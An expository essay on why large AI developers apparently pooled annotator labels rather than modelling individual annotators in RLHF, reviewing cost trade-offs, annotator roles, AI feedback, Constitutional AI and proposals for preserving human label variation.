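Outsiders can't be sure whether any of the largest AI developers models individual annotators, because the developers publish too little about their training. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for six families of language models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis found no sign that these developers had used the many "pluralistic" methods researchers have proposed for serving people with different values. The survey runs up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025.

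Much of this is inferred from what developers don't disclose. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each model family, such as who the annotators were and whether the developers filtered their judgements, and graded the answers for detail. Only GPT, Claude and Llama earned high grades, and only for their early documents. Later documents mostly cover benchmark results and new abilities. Anthropic's document for Claude 3 says that data workers select preferred outputs for training, and its Claude 4 document has a similar statement. But neither the Claude 4 document nor OpenAI's document for GPT-5 explains how the company uses such data.

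Trade secrecy is one possible reason. Chalkidis also suggests that developers turned to reasoning and tool use, had nothing new to report about human feedback, or were replacing it with AI feedback.

Academic papers also leave out a lot, even though academics have fewer secrets to protect than companies. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of tasks, but for only 19% did they report whether annotators were trained, and they released the guidelines for 34%. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a reporting checklist. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that a missing detail does not mean the researchers skipped the step, and this caution also applies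 to company documents.

If we accept that the big developers mostly did without these methods, there are several possible explanations, with different amounts of support:

| Explanation | Grade |
|---|---|
| Several labels for the same comparison cost more | Stated by OpenAI in 2022 |
| Developers wanted annotators to apply the developers' standards | Stated by OpenAI in 2022 |
| Public datasets rarely contain the necessary labels | Supported by evidence |
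| AI feedback and written principles replaced many human labels | Supported by evidence |
| A product needs one default behaviour | Inferred |
| Choosing a panel openly would invite political criticism | Inferred |
| The benefits looked small or uncertain | Inferred |

### Cost and coverage

For InstructGPT, the GPT-3 version described in the first section, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons "for cost reasons". They acknowledged that several labels per comparison could show where contractors disagreed and where one model was therefore unlikely to suit them all. They added that the average preference might be the wrong target. If a text disproportionately affects a minority group, for example, a developer might want to give more weight to annotators from that group. This is close to the idea behind jury learning, which appeared in the same year, but Ouyang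 and colleagues discussed it only as part of their work's limitations and did not pursue it there.

Labels were not expensive compared with the rest of the project. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues say the data and training runs together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did. OpenAI could presumably have paid for more labels, but it would still have had to choose between collecting more labels for the same prompts and labeling new ones. On the same budget, having five contractors label each prompt would have reduced the reward model's training set from about 33,000 prompts to about 6,600.

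For a reward model that gives each response one score, labeling more prompts once is usually better than labeling fewer prompts several times, because the noise in single labels averages out and the model learns about more subjects. Meta made a similar tradeoff for Llama 2. According to Chalkidis, it asked annotators to compare only two responses at a time, mainly to "maximize the diversity of collected prompts", and collected about 1.4 million comparisons.

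OpenAI knew who gave each label, so cost does not explain why it ignored that information. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four of them and tested the models on the fifth. If about 40 contractors shared the work equally, each ranked responses to more than 800 prompts, far more than the 45 or so ratings per person in the PRISM-X trial. OpenAI could therefore have tried an annotator-level model without buying more labels.

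The results of that test may have made the idea look unnecessary. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% from the group left out. This small difference suggests that the contractors had much in common. But all five groups came from one team that OpenAI had selected partly for agreement with its researchers, so the test could not show how well the models would predict the preferences of people outside that team.

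The contractors also agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. At that rate, a model that always picks the more popular response would match about 73% of individual labels if contractors split evenly on some comparisons and agreed on all the others, and about 84% if every comparison were equally contested. Part of the reward model's error therefore came from disagreement among contractors, which no single score could capture.

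Researchers outside the companies had less data to work with. Of the six model families that Chalkidis surveyed, only Claude has public preference data from its own development, about 160,000 pairs of responses with one accepted and one rejected in each pair. HelpSteer2 at first included only average scores. It later added individual annotations, and Xu, Santosh and Plank want other datasets to do the same. Until a dataset includes individual annotations, outsiders can't show that annotator-level methods would improve a reward model trained on it, and companies have less reason to try those methods.

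### What the annotators were for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, which means that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken. Each role calls for a different way to hire annotators and handle their answers:

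| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable annotators | People who judge as the designers would | Experts on the facts, or a sample of the community | A random, representative sample of the public |
| Quality check | Match with the designers' answers | Agreement between annotators, for questions of fact | Neither of these |
| Disagreement | Error | Error about facts, but information about a community | A conflict to settle by a fair procedure |

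Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, and its developers, Ouyang and colleagues, likewise write that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They compared the answers of applicants for labeling work with their own on which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. They expected about 75% agreement on both, although this was not a strict limit. Applicants also had to write responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7.

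In the running example, suppose the researchers judge comments as annotators 1, 2 and 3 do. Annotators 4 and 5 would match the researchers on one comment in three and fail the test. The remaining three would agree perfectly, so the dataset would contain no disagreement. A developer who screens applicants this way removes some of the disagreement before labelling begins, and no later method can recover it.

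The screened contractors still often disagreed. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, slightly less often than a second group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without a screening test (77.3%).

OpenAI also told its contractors how to settle conflicts between its goals. When labelling the training data, they were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The same person could therefore choose different responses at the two stages without changing their mind. This was largely a prescriptive task in the earlier sense, and a contractor who followed a personal ranking of the three goals would have made a mistake.

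But the instructions were not consistent. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, they asked "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", which invites a personal opinion. Coyne argues that when instructions are vague, some annotators guess at company policy, some apply what they take to be community standards and others answer for themselves. If so, some disagreement in preference data comes from annotators' different ideas of their job, and a model of individual annotators would learn those ideas along with their preferences.

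In its 2022 work on RLHF, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and it did not filter them by agreement. It chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Yet Anthropic's labels ended up in much the same form as OpenAI's. Chalkidis reports that the researchers dropped comparisons where the annotator's preference was weakest and treated all the others as equally strong. This makes sense if the labels are used to find the better response. It makes less sense if they are used as evidence of what a community thinks, and for that purpose Coyne recommends keeping the share of people on each side.

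Coyne gives jury learning as an example of authority, but a simulated jury does not automatically meet Coyne's own standards for it. Its members would have to represent the public, and the company would have to agree to be bound by their decisions. A developer who picks the jurors and can replace them after an unwelcome verdict has kept the authority. Coyne also warns against a company presenting its annotators as independent while it still makes the important decisions, which makes them seem partly responsible for harm.

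The developers' own words support this explanation for OpenAI in 2022. They wanted a model that followed their standards, and they treated contractors' differing standards as a problem to solve through hiring and instructions. We can only infer whether later teams at OpenAI or elsewhere think the same way.

### One model with one default

A company usually offers the same model to very different people, and the model has to answer even when a user has stated no preferences. Ouyang and colleagues write that nobody can train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once. They suggest models that developers could adapt to particular groups, but add that someone would still have to decide whose preferences to use, and that a model adapted to one group could affect people outside it.

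A model with a single default behavior can still present several opinions. Google's report on the first Gemini models describes a policy of giving neutral answers where an authoritative consensus exists and several perspectives where it does not. A developer can write such a rule without annotator-level labels. Those labels could help identify the questions that divide people, but a company may decide that its own staff can list the main ones.

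Jury learning would also make a company decide how many jurors come from each group and defend those numbers, which it doesn't have to do with a standard annotator pool. Critics could easily attack a published jury of twelve whether it had two conservatives or six. This may have put companies off, but that is a guess, since none of the developers' documents discussed here gives it as a reason. There is firmer evidence of a legal obstacle. Ouyang and colleagues say that they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria "for legal reasons", and instead asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. Their later survey of contractors' backgrounds was anonymous and voluntary, and only 19 people answered, so it could not have been used to link labels to groups when training a reward model.

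Coyne thinks that companies are entitled to make some of these decisions alone. Whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral is a matter of style, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Keeping such decisions inside the company also makes it clear who is responsible for them. Coyne suggests different arrangements for other questions:

- For the right dose of a medicine, annotators should supply evidence about the facts.
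- For whether it is offensive to repeat a word from a popular song, they should supply evidence about what the community thinks.
- For whether to take a stance on a political controversy, a representative public should have authority.

A developer would then need a separate pipeline for each kind of question. Coyne accepts that this takes more computation and that the developer must still decide how to weigh the different kinds of judgement when they conflict.

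Developers may also doubt that the extra work would be worthwhile. The models' predictions are less accurate for dissenters than for other people, and the PRISM-X trial found only a small gain from using individual preferences instead of pooled ones. Most of this evidence appeared years after InstructGPT, so it can't explain why developers started with pooled labels, though it might help explain why they did not switch.

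### Replacing human labels

When researchers began building reward models for individuals, developers were already using fewer human labels of any kind. Chalkidis reports Meta's statement that models generated most of the training data for Llama 3, and finds a similar shift in Alibaba's documents for Qwen 2.5.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model instead of a person compares the responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes down its reasons. The researchers then read off the probabilities it gives to the answers "1" and "2", for the first and second response. Because models tend to favour one position, they repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the results. This produces a soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4, which measures one model's confidence.

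The researchers estimated the cost of one label from 2023 prices:

| Source of the label | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Two readings of about 830 tokens, each with a 61-token explanation | $0.06 |
| Human annotator | 304 words at $0.11 per 50 words | $0.67 |

The AI label is about eleven times cheaper than a human label. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI system, and it is for only one human label per comparison. Five human labels would cost $3.35, or 56 times as much as the AI label, so the price gap is much wider for a developer who wants to measure disagreement.

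Human evaluators liked the resulting models about equally. They preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback exactly as often as those from the model trained on human feedback. In conversations, they preferred the AI-feedback model's help 52% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Its responses were harmless 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. The models did this well even though reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting what people preferred. On helpfulness, these reward models were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for those trained on human labels.

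These are good reasons for a developer who wants the highest average approval to stop paying for human labels. But they tell us little about minorities, since a 50% win rate can result from two opposed camps. Lee and colleagues also checked how often AI labels for summaries matched human ones using only comparisons on which the human annotator had been highly confident, so the comparisons most likely to divide people were probably under-represented.

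In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge responses. Anthropic's list for Claude draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encourages the model to consider non-Western perspectives. OpenAI states in its document for GPT-5 that it trained its models to follow its safety policies. People can debate a principle's wording before training begins, and a company can revise it without hiring anyone to relabel the data. However, a principle such as "avoid harmful responses" doesn't resolve hard cases, so the model settles them in ways it learned from its training data. Coyne describes the result as a mixture of the designers' judgement and whatever moral views or community standards that data contains.

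The public can help write the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, researchers working with Anthropic asked about 1,000 adults in the United States to contribute to a constitution, then trained a model on the result. Chalkidis reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and was more responsive on contentious topics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from this exercise. If so, members of the public influenced a commercial model in a way that a contractor outvoted by other annotators cannot. But the participants only influence the wording of the principle. The model interprets it in each conversation, and nobody asks them whether they agree with the interpretation.

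Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no annotators because software checks the answers. Developers can't use it to judge which of two condolence letters is kinder, but it competes with human feedback for their time and money. Chalkidis notes that Mistral limited alignment for its Magistral model to problems with verifiable solutions.

Finally, users can tell a chatbot what they want. This may resolve many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in preference data, since someone who likes short answers can ask for them. Companies then have less need to predict each person's taste from old ratings. But personalisation serves only the user. If a user asks for a joke about immigrants, the immigrants have no say in the response. Jury learning was designed for decisions like this, which affect people other than the user.

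There is good evidence that these substitutes took over work from human annotators, but no comparable evidence that developers chose them to avoid dealing with disagreement. Lower cost and better results in mathematics and programming would have been reason enough to adopt them.

### Variation as an end in itself

The usual argument for keeping annotators' disagreements is that they make models better. That argument loses its force if AI feedback produces an equally popular chatbot for less money. In a position paper published in July 2026, Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that developers should preserve human label variation whether or not it improves performance. They call it a *Selbstzweck* (German for "an end in itself") because it embodies the variety of human values. Since language models now advise very large numbers of people and can shape their political beliefs, they argue that developers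 should consider how everyone consulting the same model affects society, as well as test whether each answer is good.

The first of their four proposals for preference datasets is to recruit annotators as a survey organisation would, by defining the population the model will serve and setting quotas for the groups within it. If some groups are still underrepresented, the developer can give their answers more weight. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students were 10% of annotators. The response that mentioned the grants was preferred by 95% of them and 40% of the other annotators, or 46% overall. If low-income students make up 20% of the chatbot's users, weighting their answers to match raises the overall share to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 51%. This method requires a record of each annotator's group but no model of individuals, so a company could adopt it more easily than a jury.

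The second proposal is to release every annotator's labels, and the third is to collect several kinds of feedback, such as ratings as well as comparisons.

The fourth deals with cases that require a single decision. Courts often have to issue one binding ruling when judges disagree, but they can publish the dissenting opinions with it. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI systems could likewise give one answer while documenting the dissenting views. This is a good reply to the objection that a product needs one default. A company could train its chatbot on the majority's choice and still record who disagreed and why, which would let it reconsider later. To do this, it would need more than one person to judge each comparison.

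Xu and colleagues accept that all this would take more money and computation, but they don't estimate how much. Lee and colleagues estimate that human labeling costs $0.67 per label, so 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000 with one label each and $335,000 with five. Their estimate is for summaries. Chatbot responses are often longer, which could raise the price, and careful recruitment would add to it. Even so, the total would be small for a company that trains frontier models, which suggests that adoption by such companies depends mainly on whether they want the information.

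The argument that human variation has intrinsic value is weaker when applied to what a chatbot should do. The raters in Sap and colleagues' study who saw little racism in anti-Black posts were part of that variation too. If variation is valuable in itself, that is a reason to keep their labels in a dataset, but not to let them shape the model's answers.

It also applies only to real differences between people. Xu and colleagues say that annotation errors have no such value and that better training and clearer guidelines can often reduce them. But they concede that reliably telling errors from real differences is still hard, and that even annotators' written reasons do not fully solve the problem.
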